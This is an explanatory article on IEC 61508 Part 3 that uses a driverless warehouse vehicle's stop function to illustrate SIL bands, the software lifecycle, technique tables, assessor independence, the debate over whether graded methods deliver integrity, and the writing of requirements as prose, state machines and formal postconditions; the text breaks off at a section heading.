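# IEC 61508 Part 3: specifying, testing and tracing safety-critical software, including learned models

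## What IEC 61508 Part 3 is and the terms it uses

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep people safe, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant or the interlock that stops a press when someone opens its guard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a body of national committees, published the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010. The standard has seven parts. Part 1 covers safety management and the analysis of hazards and risks, Part 2 covers hardware, and Part 3 covers software. Part 4 defines the terms, and Parts 5 to 7 give examples, guidance and descriptions of techniques.

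Part 3 applies to all software in a safety-related system, including the operating system and firmware, and to the tools developers use to build that software. Developers have to apply it together with Parts 1 and 2, because work under those parts produces the software's safety requirements. Several industries have their own standards derived from IEC 61508, such as IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61511 for process plants. A manufacturer normally looks to its industry's standard first, and uses IEC 61508 itself where no such standard exists or where it wants to sell one component into several industries.

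### Functional safety and a vehicle that must stop

The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs (IEC, 2022). On a warehouse vehicle, a brake that engages when a sensor detects a person provides functional safety. A foam bumper also makes the vehicle safer, but it falls outside functional safety because it has no inputs to respond to.

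A safety function is an action that a system must carry out to reach or keep a safe state. Its description specifies what the function must do, based on the hazard analysis, and how dependably it must do it, based on the risk assessment. The required dependability is given as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest. In IEC's example, a valve on a pressure vessel should open within 2 seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and this function has SIL 2.

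A driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse needs a similar function. It must stop when a person is within 2 m ahead and it is moving faster than 0.3 m/s, or whenever its distance sensor reports a fault. As a formula:

stop = (near AND moving) OR fault

The three true-or-false inputs have eight combinations, and five of them require a stop: the four in which the sensor reports a fault, and the one in which a person is near, the vehicle is moving and the sensor is healthy. Part 4 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines the terms "equipment under control", which here is the vehicle, and "safe state", which here is standing still. IEC prescribes no SIL for any particular function, so somebody has to do a risk assessment, which this example assumes puts the function at SIL 2. A site with more people on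 foot might need SIL 3, and several of Part 3's requirements differ between those two levels.

### Two kinds of failure

Random hardware failures come from physical degradation. For example, the laser in the distance sensor may dim with age, or the contacts of a relay may weld together. These failures happen unpredictably and usually affect one vehicle at a time.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists conditions that can expose the mistake, such as a particular combination of inputs, a feature of the environment or incorrect data from a sensor. For example, a programmer might compare a distance in centimetres with a threshold of 2 that was meant in metres. A person 1.5 m away then gives a reading of 150, so the program registers nobody nearby and the vehicle drives on. Every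 other vehicle in the fleet will do the same, regardless of its age.

In the 1970s designers worried mainly about random failures, but with complex systems they also had to address systematic ones. IEC gives the importance of systematic failures as the reason for having SILs. It cites a study, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, changes made after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. The exact shares deserve little weight because the sample is small: 44% is only fifteen incidents. Still, nearly two thirds of the failures were present before the systems entered service, and the specification was the primary cause nearly three times as often as design and implementation.

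The vehicle's rule can fail in this way even if the code has no errors. Suppose the vehicle takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². Its stopping distance from speed v is 0.3v + v²/3, which from 2 m/s comes to 1.93 m, just inside the 2 m limit. If the site later raises the top speed to 2.5 m/s, the stopping distance from that speed is 2.83 m. The program detects a person at 2 m and issues the stop command as specified, but the vehicle still hits the person.

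### The four SIL bands

Each SIL corresponds to a range of failure rates or failure probabilities. The software company itemis and the industrial instrument maker PR electronics agree on the figures for both. The last column, from IEC's overview, gives the factor by which the function reduces the frequency of the harmful event.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (low demand) | Risk reduction |
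|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |

The per-demand column is for functions that act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. For these, the risk reduction is the inverse of the failure probability. If an accident would kill someone once in 10 years without protection, a function with a risk reduction of 80 reduces that to once in 800 years. Its probability of failure on demand is 1 in 80, or 0.0125, which is in the SIL 1 band. One box in IEC's overview mistakenly places a risk reduction of 80 in the SIL 2 band. The two columns differ by a factor of ten thousand because a year has roughly ten thousand hours.

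People walk in front of a warehouse vehicle many times a shift, so the per-hour column applies to its stop function. A hundred vehicles running 5,000 hours a year each accumulate half a million hours. The stop function would fail dangerously in the fleet about once every two years at the upper limit of SIL 2, which is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and about once every twenty years at the upper limit of SIL 3.

The bands stop at 10⁻⁹ per hour and 10⁻⁵ per demand because IEC regards those figures as the best that a single, relatively complex system can currently achieve. If a risk assessment shows that a lower figure is needed, the required risk reduction has to be divided among several systems.

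### Why software gets methods instead of a number

An engineer can check hardware against the band by adding up failure rates. Suppose the distance sensor fails dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the brake 2 × 10⁻⁷. The function needs all three, so the total is 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within SIL 2. The individual rates come from experience with large numbers of similar parts, which wear out at different times.

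That sum does not include the program inside the controller. The program does not wear out, and it produces the same result each time it has the same inputs and internal state. How often it fails therefore depends on whether it contains a mistake and how often the warehouse produces the conditions that expose it. The developers do not know whether a mistake remains, since they would correct any they knew of, and how often those conditions occur varies from site to site. The IEC holds that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

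IEC instead asks developers to follow a defined lifecycle and apply techniques for avoiding, finding and controlling mistakes. The techniques become more demanding as the SIL rises. If developers meet all the requirements, IEC allows them to claim that the function has achieved its target failure measure.

That claim is a convention. IEC says the requirements rest on "experience and judgement" from industry. No experiment ties the SIL 2 set of techniques to fewer than 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, or shows that the SIL 3 set is ten times better. An assessor who accepts a program at SIL 2 is judging that the team worked in a way experienced engineers consider sufficient for that level. Hardware designs also contain systematic faults, and Part 2 treats those in much the same way; the calculated failure rate covers only random hardware failures.

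A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to brake, so IEC 61508 grades the individual elements separately, by systematic capability (SC). SC runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and measures the confidence that an element is free of systematic faults that matter at the corresponding SIL. An operating system with SC 2 is fit for the vehicle's SIL 2 function as far as systematic faults are concerned, provided the integrator follows the instructions supplied with it. Suppliers often call such an element "SIL 2 software", which leaves out the condition about instructions and suggests that buying the element is enough to make the whole function dependable.

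The chip maker Microchip explains in *Rationale* that combining two sufficiently independent elements of SC N can raise the grade by one, to SC N+1 at most, and that designers may do this only once. The higher grade depends entirely on the elements' independence. Running two copies of the same distance program on two processors protects against a broken processor, but a mix-up of centimetres and metres in the program would make both copies fail at the same time.

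### The software lifecycle in clause 7

Clause 7, the body of Part 3, divides the work into phases, each with its own inputs, requirements and outputs. The numbering below follows the 2010 edition and is unchanged in the draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025).

| Clause | Phase | What it means for the vehicle |
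|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | Software safety requirements specification | The team writes down the stop rule, its SIL, its time limits and its behaviour in every operating mode |
| 7.3 | Validation plan | The team decides how it will show that the finished vehicle stops, and what counts as a pass |
| 7.4.3 | Architecture | Designers divide the software into modules for distance, speed, decision and brake, and keep route planning from disturbing them |
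| 7.4.4 | Support tools and programming language | The team chooses and justifies its compiler, language and test tools |
| 7.4.5 | Detailed design | Designers fix what each module does and what passes between modules |
| 7.4.6 | Code | Programmers write the modules to a coding standard |
| 7.4.7 | Module testing | Testers run the decision module alone, for example on all eight input combinations |
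| 7.4.8 | Software integration testing | Testers run the modules together |
| 7.5 | Integration with the hardware | The software runs on the real controller with the real sensor and brake |
| 7.6 | Operation and modification procedures | The team writes instructions for those who will run and change the software |
| 7.7 | Validation | The team carries out the plan from 7.3 |
| 7.8 | Modification | Engineers analyse the effects of a change before they make it |
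| 7.9 | Verification | Reviewers check the output of each phase against its inputs |

Engineers usually draw these phases as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through architecture and design to code, and the right arm runs up through the tests, with module tests opposite the module design and validation opposite the requirements. Verification happens at every phase and checks, for example, whether the detailed design agrees with the architecture, while validation happens near the end and checks whether the complete system meets its safety requirements. The table's order doesn't quite match the order in time, because verification runs throughout and modification may come years after delivery. To make a modification, the team returns to the earliest phase that the change affects. For the rise in top speed described above, that would be the requirements phase, where the 2 m is specified,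 even if the programmers had to change only one constant.

A team may adapt the lifecycle if it justifies the change on safety grounds. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors and developers, allows a small project to combine architecture and detailed design in one document. It also allows incremental development and generating code from a formally verified model.

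Clause 6 covers planning and configuration management, which is the control of versions and changes. Clause 8 covers functional safety assessment, an independent judgement of whether the system has achieved the required integrity. The 61508 Association reproduces the table that sets the assessor's minimum independence. At SIL 2 the minimum is either an independent person or an independent department, and at SIL 3 it is either an independent department or an independent organisation. Novel technology, greater complexity and a lack of experience with similar designs are all reasons to require the stricter option. A vehicle that detects people with a neural network would probably meet all three conditions.

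### Annexes A to D

Clause 7 specifies what developers should achieve in each phase and leaves most of the methods to the annexes. Annex A is normative, so compliance depends on it. For most phases, it has a table of techniques that uses letters to show how strongly IEC recommends each technique at each SIL. Annex B is informative and breaks some of those entries down. For example, a table in Annex A lists "static analysis" on one line, and a table in Annex B lists the kinds of static analysis. Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* names both annexes among the places where the standard explicitly depends on SIL.

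Annex C, also informative, links techniques to the properties they should produce, such as completeness or freedom from ambiguity in a specification, and ranks how rigorously each technique can establish them. Annex D, which is normative, sets the contents of the safety manual that must accompany a reusable software element. In the manual, the supplier states the element's systematic capability and the conditions under which that claim holds. The safety manual for the vehicle's operating system contains the instructions the integrator has to follow.

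### Which edition applies, and where to read it

The second edition, from April 2010, is in force. The draft of the third went to national committees in February 2025, and voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026. IEC had not published the result at the start of December 2026, when its catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still listed the new edition as in development. The UK-based 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects it early in 2027. The catalogue already uses the designation "IEC 61508-3:2026", so if a contract or certificate cites it, it is worth asking which text the parties used. The new edition separates the required SIL more clearly from the achieved systematic capability, and it revises the treatment of formal methods, traceability, tools and AI.

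The Estonian standards body sells a PDF of Part 3, as IEC (2010) published it, for 540.23 euros including tax. BSI (2010) sells an identical text in Britain as BS EN 61508-3:2010. The closest free substitute is the 61508 Association's guide, whose current version dates from October 2024. In the guide, CASS stands for Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems, and a TOE, or target of evaluation, is one requirement or group of requirements from the standard. For each TOE, the guide identifies the relevant clauses, paraphrases the objective, gives advice and lists the evidence an assessor should look for.

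The Association intends people to use the guide alongside the standard, and a developer who has to defend a disputed point to an assessor will need the original clause. The guide addresses software in devices such as transmitters and programmable controllers, sets conditions on its use at SIL 3, and covers SIL 4 only in part. Its wording is sometimes unreliable. For example, a reader could take its one remark on agile development as either a permission or a ban.

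## Choosing techniques for the required integrity level and defending the choice

The technique tables in Annex A have a row for each technique and a column for each SIL, with a recommendation code in every cell. A team uses the tables first to choose its methods and later to defend the choice to an assessor.

The letters quoted below come from IEC (1997), the final draft of the first edition. The second edition uses the same codes but adds rows, including some for traceability, so a team should check each letter against its own copy of the standard.

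### The four codes and the lettered alternatives

| Code | Meaning | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| HR | Highly recommended | If it leaves the technique out, explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement |
| R | Recommended, less strongly than HR | Consider it; no duty to justify a single omission |
| – | No recommendation for or against | Nothing |
| NR | Positively not recommended | If it uses the technique, explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement |

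No code bans a technique or strictly requires one. For example, from SIL 2 upwards the standard rates dynamic reconfiguration, in which running software reorganizes itself around a failed part, as NR (not recommended). A vehicle designer could still use it with a good enough reason, although a vehicle that can stop when its sensor fails hardly needs it. The designer should explain the choice during safety planning, when the method is still easy to change.

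Rows with different numbers are separate techniques. Where a letter follows the number, the rows are alternatives and the team needs only one of them. The 1997 table for the software safety requirements specification shows both cases:

| Row | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer-aided specification tools | R | R | HR | HR |
| 2a | Semi-formal methods | R | R | HR | HR |
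| 2b | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |

At SIL 3 the team should use a specification tool and either a semi-formal method, such as a state diagram, or a formal one, whose notation has an exact mathematical meaning. Read literally, the table still allows a state diagram without a formal method at SIL 4, but the 61508 Association's assessors look for a formal method at that level.

Annex B divides "semi-formal methods" into six notations, including truth tables, state diagrams and sequence diagrams, and five of the six are highly recommended (HR) at SIL 3. A single stop function doesn't need five notations, and IEC requires the team only to select appropriate ones. Annex B was normative in the 1997 draft, but IEC (2010) made it informative, which gives a team more room to argue for its own selection. A technique that appears in no table may also be acceptable.

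Most of the recommended work is the same at neighbouring levels. Annex A of the 1997 draft has 65 rows, of which 26 carry HR at SIL 2 and 42 at SIL 3. The sixteen rows that change include defensive programming (code that checks its own inputs and results) and the use of a restricted language subset. The language subset rises the most, from a dash to HR. If a site's new risk assessment raises the vehicle's function from SIL 2 to SIL 3 after the programmers have written the code in unrestricted C, they may have to rewrite much of it or justify it line by line.

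### Annex C's properties and levels of rigour

Two teams can both claim to have used "semi-formal methods" when one only sketched a state diagram on a whiteboard and the other checked every transition in its diagram. Annex C of IEC 61508-3 distinguishes their work by which property it established and how firmly.

For a requirements specification the main properties are completeness, correctness and freedom from specification faults. A complete specification covers every safety requirement that the system places on the software. A correct one states the behaviour those requirements call for, and one free of specification faults has no ambiguities or contradictions of its own. IEC grades the evidence for each property on a scale of rigour, which the Association reproduces:

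| Rigour | Evidence that the property holds | Examples | Minimum for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Few or no objective acceptance criteria | Black-box tests chosen by judgement; field trials | SIL 1 and 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence, with any exceptions justified | Tests or analysis with a coverage measure; a checklist with known coverage | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the property holds | Formal proof; adherence to design constraints that guarantee the property | SIL 4, or the highest rigour available |

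R1 to R3 have nothing to do with the letter R for "recommended".

Suppose the team claims that the vehicle's stop rule covers every combination of inputs. At R1, an experienced engineer reads the rule and finds nothing missing. At R2, the team lists all eight combinations of "near", "moving" and "fault" and checks that each has an outcome. With only eight cases, this check is practically a proof. Once the specification also covers measured distances, speeds and delays, there are too many combinations to list, and R3 requires reasoning about all of them at once.

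Annex C is informative, and IEC cautions against applying it mechanically because properties can conflict. Defensive code, for instance, makes a program less simple. The Association still makes the minimum rigour an assessment requirement, and it counts a technique as R1 unless the guide marks it higher. A developer whose assessor uses that guide should treat the minimum as binding.

### Specifying the stop rule at SIL 2 and at SIL 3

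The vehicle's team has to decide how to write down the rule stop = (near AND moving) OR fault. This is what changes between the two levels, with the Association's guidance added to IEC's letters:

| | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | Structured sentences may be enough; a semi-formal method is R | A semi-formal method is HR |
| Specification tool | R | HR |
| Traceability | Each software requirement links to a system requirement | Links in both directions are HR |
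| Completeness | A reviewer's judgement | A checklist whose coverage the team can justify |
| Correctness | A reviewer's judgement | Analysis of every state, or full comparison with a simulation |

At SIL 2 the team writes numbered sentences, adds the eight-row truth table because it takes almost no effort, and has a colleague review both. Every row has an outcome, and the specification passes the review.

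At SIL 3 the team draws a state diagram with two states, Driving and Stopped, and must label each arrow with the condition that triggers it. The arrow from Stopped back to Driving has no obvious label. Once the vehicle has stopped for a person, "moving" is false, so the rule as written no longer requires a stop. The vehicle may pull away, exceed 0.3 m/s, stop again and edge towards the person in small jerks. The truth table could not show this because it does not represent earlier states. The team adds a requirement that the vehicle stay stopped until the person has left.

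A good reviewer might notice the same gap at SIL 2, and the team could still draw the diagram, but at that level it can skip the diagram without giving a reason.

Suppose the SIL 3 team doesn't want to buy a specification tool. The Association's guide rates such tools HR at SIL 3 in one passage and only recommended in another. IEC's 1997 table rates them HR, so it is safest to write a justification for not using one. The Association adds that the number of requirements matters, so the team can argue that it has few. A usable entry in the safety plan might read: "The stop function has 14 requirements. We keep them in one version-controlled table, and a script rejects duplicate numbers and undefined terms at every change. We will adopt a tool if the number passes 50." An assessor can check each part of that entry, unlike "Not applicable, small project."

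### Who may assess

IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent at higher SILs. An independent person has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it, but may work in the same department. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and resources.

| Minimum independence | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
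|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | HR | HR1 | NR | NR |
| Independent department | – | HR2 | HR1 | NR |
| Independent organisation | – | – | HR2 | HR |

Only one of HR1 and HR2 applies to a given project. If HR1 applies, the HR2 entry in the same column imposes no requirement, and if HR2 applies, the HR1 entry counts as NR. Novelty, complexity, inexperience, a lack of standardised design features and extensive changes to the requirements all favour HR2. The SIL 2 vehicle with a conventional laser sensor and a team that has built three like it could reasonably use an independent person. The team should record that reasoning, because elsewhere in the guide the Association omits the choice and lists a person for SIL 1, a department for SIL 2 and an organisation for SIL 3 and 4.

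The boundaries depend on management structure more than on company names. A large manufacturer may have an internal safety group separate enough to count as an independent organisation, while a firm of six people may have to hire an outsider even to get an independent person.

A favourable assessment doesn't bind a regulator. Britain's Health and Safety Executive took part in meetings on the Association's guide, but its inspectors can still decide that an assessment under the guide isn't enough evidence of safety.

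### How an assessor samples the evidence

An assessor seldom has time to check every requirement, and the Association calls for a "representative sample", but its criteria favour requirements that are likely to have problems. The assessor concentrates on requirements that have changed and on those involving timing, interfaces, mathematical algorithms, control mechanisms and complex logic, and samples more wherever difficulties turn up. It is a warning sign if a requirement has gone through many versions or people struggled to agree on it.

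The assessor should not pick requirements at random, because if 3 of 60 are faulty, a random sample of 10 misses all three 57% of the time. For the vehicle, an assessor following the criteria would choose the 2 m threshold, the reaction time, the sensor's fault signal and the conditions for restarting. However, the result cannot be used to estimate the overall proportion of faulty requirements, because the assessor chose the sample for its difficulty.

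Many of the checks concern paperwork. The assessor confirms that the specification has a revision number, that its authors are those named in the project plan, and that somebody reviewed and approved it. In the accompanying template, the 61508 Association (2024) requires the assessor's comments to cite the sections of the documents that contain the evidence. For the techniques, there must be evidence that the team selected, justified and used them.

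### The dispute over whether the methods deliver the integrity

The SIL began as a way to avoid putting numbers on software. According to *Software SILs*, in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced a "level of safety integrity" when engineers thought they could not treat software faults probabilistically. The levels described the required behaviour of a safety function and also labelled sets of development methods. IEC 61508 later added target rates for dangerous failures. Critics question whether the methods should be tied to these rates.

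IEC's 1997 draft claims that, other things being equal, the HR techniques in the tables are more effective than the R techniques at preventing systematic faults or, in the architecture, at controlling those that remain. But a note for assessors in the same draft warns that choosing techniques from the annexes does not by itself guarantee the required integrity. The assessor should also ask whether the methods fit together and suit the problem, and whether the developers fully understand them.

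Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, wrote that he knew of no reliable measurements of quality at SIL 1 or above that depend only on the methods used. He did know of companies with measured results, such as the British firm Praxis HIS, which had demonstrated code with up to a hundred times fewer errors than the 1 to 3 per thousand lines he considered typical of safety-critical software. Such results also reflect a company's culture and staff continuity, so another firm that chooses the same techniques cannot assume it will achieve the same result.

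Testing the finished program cannot show that it meets the higher integrity levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the statisticians Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 1993 that nobody can confirm numerically that software has reached ultra-high dependability.

Other critics doubt that assessors can judge conformance consistently. In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, Fusani and Lami (2014) drew on their years of assessing companies while working at a research institute in Pisa. They found that some popular standards gave little guidance on how, or how extensively, to apply the listed techniques, and that evaluators relied on their own interpretations instead. They also saw engineers write documents late, "to show to inspectors", when the next phase of work should have depended on them. In one case, disagreement over how to use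 IEC 61508-3 halted a large European infrastructure project. Confidentiality kept them from giving details, so their examples are testimony from experienced assessors and don't show how common the problems are.

#### What the measurements from aviation show

The closest thing to a measurement concerns DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software with levels from A, the strictest, to E. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reports that Andy German ran static analysis, which examines code without executing it, on software for the C-130J military transport. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. The programming language seemed to matter, as C had consistently high anomaly rates, while SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for rigorous analysis, consistently achieved one anomaly per 250 lines.

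This is weak evidence against graded methods. Levels A and B require much the same work, so similar anomaly rates are unsurprising, and an anomaly in the code is not necessarily a dangerous failure. Daniels gives no sample sizes. The language result gives some support to IEC's tables, which include rows for a suitable language and a language subset, but different teams may have written the code in each language.

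Daniels proposed a cleaner experiment. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as OpenSSL, to Level D. A second team would verify the same program to Level C and then do the extra work for B and A in turn. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show how many more defects the extra work at each level uncovers.

#### The defence

Defenders can point to the safety record. Daniels counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service in 2014 and found no loss of an aircraft in passenger service that anyone had attributed to software failure. He quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thought the standard was effective, probably because its prescriptions are based on experience and people follow them diligently. Rushby added that safety culture and conservatism outside the standard may also contribute.

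The safety record is less clear than it looks. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software acted, as designed, on false sensor readings. Daniels had already noted that in most incidents the software correctly implemented unsafe requirements. Graydon and Holloway (2015), reporting in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* on a May 2014 workshop about how to test such standards, find the argument from history unconvincing. Careful developers might produce both good conformance and safe software, with neither causing the other. Nobody has measured the correlation between conformance and safety, and past success with simple systems may not carry over to complex or autonomous ones.

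A better defence gives good reasons for following the tables but does not support inferring a failure rate from them. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard might "work" by making particular mistakes less likely, teaching good practice, keeping incompetent firms out of the market, or giving assessors the leverage to demand a safer design. Some requirements are also hard to dispute. For example, if a team loses track of which version of the program it tested, the test results are worthless whatever the SIL. Several workshop participants believed that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard. If so, the standard mainly benefits the other teams.

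#### Proposals for closing the gap

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests connecting methods with numbers by estimating the probability that assessed software contains no fault of the relevant kind. Software without such a fault will never fail in that way. An assessor who is 90% sure that the stop software has no dangerous fault can therefore be at least 90% sure that a fleet of a hundred vehicles will have no dangerous software failure in ten years, or five million hours of combined operation. A constant failure rate at the upper limit of SIL 3 would give only a 61% chance of the same result.

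Justifying the 90% is the hard part. One suggested method is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed requirements. Another is to count the systems in service that have never failed for that reason. Both methods have acknowledged weaknesses.

In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) considers it infeasible to link standards to accident rates. He proposes a more modest test of whether higher integrity levels reduce uncertainty about the software more than lower ones. Experts could first check this on paper, then use experiments and company data if the results looked promising. He suspects that the railway software standard EN 50128 would fail because of how its requirements are stated. A similar question applies to the IEC 61508-3 tables, because a team that already uses every recommended (R) technique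 at SIL 2 has few left to add at SIL 3.

Ladkin proposes changing Part 3 itself so that developers demonstrate rigorously that each stage, from the functional specification down to the executable code, fulfils the one before it. He would replace the present semi-formal and formal rows with a single row for formal methods, HR at every SIL, and add a supplementary table dividing that row into 26 specific activities. He would also redefine the software SILs using failure rates high enough to demonstrate by testing. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition keeps the existing structure, with Annex A still a normative guide to selecting techniques.

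One of Ladkin's proposals, which needs no change to the standard, is that developers state, for each technique, which tool they used and what property of the software they established with it. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list calls the present treatment "check-boxy" because it records whether a team used formal methods but not how. For the vehicle, "semi-formal methods: yes" would become "state diagram, every transition checked by script; no path leads from Stopped to Driving while a person is within 2 m", and an assessor could rerun the script.

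## Writing the software safety requirements, from plain text to formal proof

Under clause 7.2 of Part 3, the team derives the software safety requirements specification from the safety requirements for the whole system, including the sensor and the brake. VTT, a Finnish research institute that reviewed safety-critical software in machinery, reports that most defects arise in the requirements and the architecture, before anyone writes code.

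### What the specification has to contain

The 61508 Association breaks the clause down into items for an assessor to check. The right-hand column gives examples of what the vehicle's team might write.

| Subject | What the team must specify | For the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Modes of operation | Requirements for every mode and every change of mode | Start-up, automatic, manual, maintenance; what happens if someone selects manual during a stop |
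| Timing | Response time, including at maximum load | Brake command within 50 ms of a sensor reading |
| Accuracy | Permitted error | Distance error of at most 50 mm |
| Fault handling | How the system reaches and keeps a safe state, and how it announces the fault | On a sensor fault, brake, stay stopped and light a red lamp |
| Self-monitoring | Checks on the software itself, the electronics, the sensors and the actuators | Memory test at start-up; a timer that applies the brake if the program hangs |
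| Incoming data | Response to invalid, out-of-range or late values | A reading older than 100 ms counts as a fault |
| Settings | Permitted ranges, and protection against corruption and unauthorised change | Only a supervisor can change the 2 m limit |
| Separation | A clear boundary between safety functions and the rest, with evidence that the rest cannot interfere | Route planning cannot take processor time from the stop function |

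Some of these entries depend on each other. At 2 m/s the vehicle needs 1.93 m to stop, which leaves a 7 cm margin within the 2 m limit. If the sensor overstates distances by 10 cm, the person is only 1.9 m away when the program reads 2 m, and the vehicle hits them. The team can require a better sensor, a faster reaction or a longer limit. If it doesn't specify the sensor's accuracy, the hardware engineers may buy one that is too inaccurate for the stop rule to prevent a collision.

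The time limit comes from a similar calculation. Without braking, the vehicle would reach a person 2 m away in one second. Braking takes up 1.33 m of that distance, which leaves 0.67 m, or 0.33 seconds, for the brake to take hold. The vehicle's reaction time of 0.3 seconds just meets this limit, but it covers the sensor, program and brake together, so the software specification should state the program's share.

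Besides sampling individual requirements, the assessor looks for signs that hardware and software engineers worked together. One is that the software engineers went through the hardware's failure analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail, and asked how the program would respond. Suppose the list includes a sensor that gets stuck repeating its last reading. If that reading was 5 m, the program will keep treating the path as clear, without any fault signal. The team then needs another requirement, for example that the software must treat identical readings for a full second while the vehicle is moving as a fault.

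The programmers who will implement the specification must also review it. Normally they should not have written it, and they must be able to read its notation. A team that hires a specialist to write a mathematical specification will not meet this requirement if its own programmers cannot follow the mathematics. A review by colleagues is probably enough at SIL 1, while the 61508 Association recommends more formal inspections at higher levels.

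### One requirement written three ways

#### A plain sentence

Suppose the first draft reads: "The vehicle shall stop when a person is within 2 m and it is moving faster than 0.3 m/s or the sensor reports a fault." The writer meant (near AND moving) OR fault, but a programmer could also read it as near AND (moving OR fault). The two readings agree on six of the eight input combinations. When the sensor reports a fault and detects nobody nearby, the first reading requires a stop and the second does not. A broken sensor may well detect nobody, so under the second reading the vehicle could keep moving when a fault prevents it from detecting people.

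Splitting the sentence removes this ambiguity: "The vehicle shall brake whenever the sensor reports a fault, whether or not it detects a person." But a sentence with only one reading can still leave boundary cases undecided, which *The Use of Formal Methods* treats separately as a lack of rigour. For example, the team has to decide whether someone standing at 2.1 m with an arm stretched out to 1.9 m is "within 2 m", and whether "stop" means that the program has applied the brake or that the wheels have stopped turning.

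The same chapter recommends checking for relative completeness, meaning that the requirements rule out every dangerous behaviour that can be described in the specification's own vocabulary. With the words "distance", "speed" and "fault", the team can describe a vehicle pulling away with somebody 1 m in front of it, so it has to decide whether to forbid that. It needs hazard analysis to find cases these words cannot describe, such as a person lying on the floor below the laser beam.

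#### A state machine

The team's earlier diagram had two states, Driving and Stopped, and the vehicle had to stay stopped until the person left. Once the team considers faults as well, it has to split Stopped into two:

| From | Condition | To |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on | None | Fault stop |
| Driving | Fault | Fault stop |
| Driving | No fault, person within 2 m, speed above 0.3 m/s | Person stop |
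| Person stop | Fault | Fault stop |
| Person stop | No fault, nobody within 2 m | Driving |
| Fault stop | No fault, and someone presses reset | Person stop |

To fill in the last row, the team has to decide whether a vehicle may restart by itself when a fault disappears, which the plain sentence does not specify. A loose cable, for example, could make the fault signal come and go repeatedly. The first row defines what the vehicle does at power-on, before the sensor has given any reading. After a reset, the vehicle enters Person stop so that it checks for people before it moves.

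At SIL 3, the 61508 Association expects the team to define which type of state machine it is using, because engineers can interpret the same diagram differently. One might write a program that reads its inputs every 20 ms, and another a program that reacts to every change. A 5 ms fault signal could stop a vehicle running the second program but go undetected in one running the first. *The Use of Formal Methods* gives the same warning about UML, a widely used family of software diagrams in which a drawing may not have a single precise meaning.

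#### Preconditions and postconditions

A formal version describes one cycle of the program. The program reads the distance d in millimetres, the speed v in millimetres per second, and the fault and reset signals. The state is s before the cycle and s′ after it. The precondition is what the program may assume about its inputs, and the postconditions are what it must then guarantee.

```
Precondition
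  0 ≤ d ≤ 10000  and  0 ≤ v ≤ 2000

Postconditions
  1. if fault, then s′ = Fault stop
  2. if d ≤ 2000 and v > 300, then s′ ≠ Driving
  3. if d ≤ 2000 and s ≠ Driving, then s′ ≠ Driving
  4. if s = Fault stop and not reset, then s′ = Fault stop
  5. if d > 2000, not fault and s ≠ Fault stop, then s′ = Driving
```

The postconditions guarantee nothing when the precondition is false, so the team has to decide what ensures that it is true. Some sensors return a value such as 65,535 when they receive no echo. The team could have another module convert such readings into faults, or drop the limit on d and handle them here. The limit on v records the assumption that 2 m is enough only up to 2 m/s, which was easy to miss in the other versions. If the site raises the top speed to 2.5 m/s, the vehicle violates a written condition, and a proof or a run-time check can detect that.

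Postcondition 5 is needed because a vehicle that never moves would satisfy the other four. The team will also notice that no postcondition covers a vehicle already creeping towards a person at 0.2 m/s. The case was easy to miss because "moving" in the original rule meant "faster than 0.3 m/s". Somebody now has to decide whether bumping into a person at such a low speed is acceptable.

### How strongly the standard recommends formal methods

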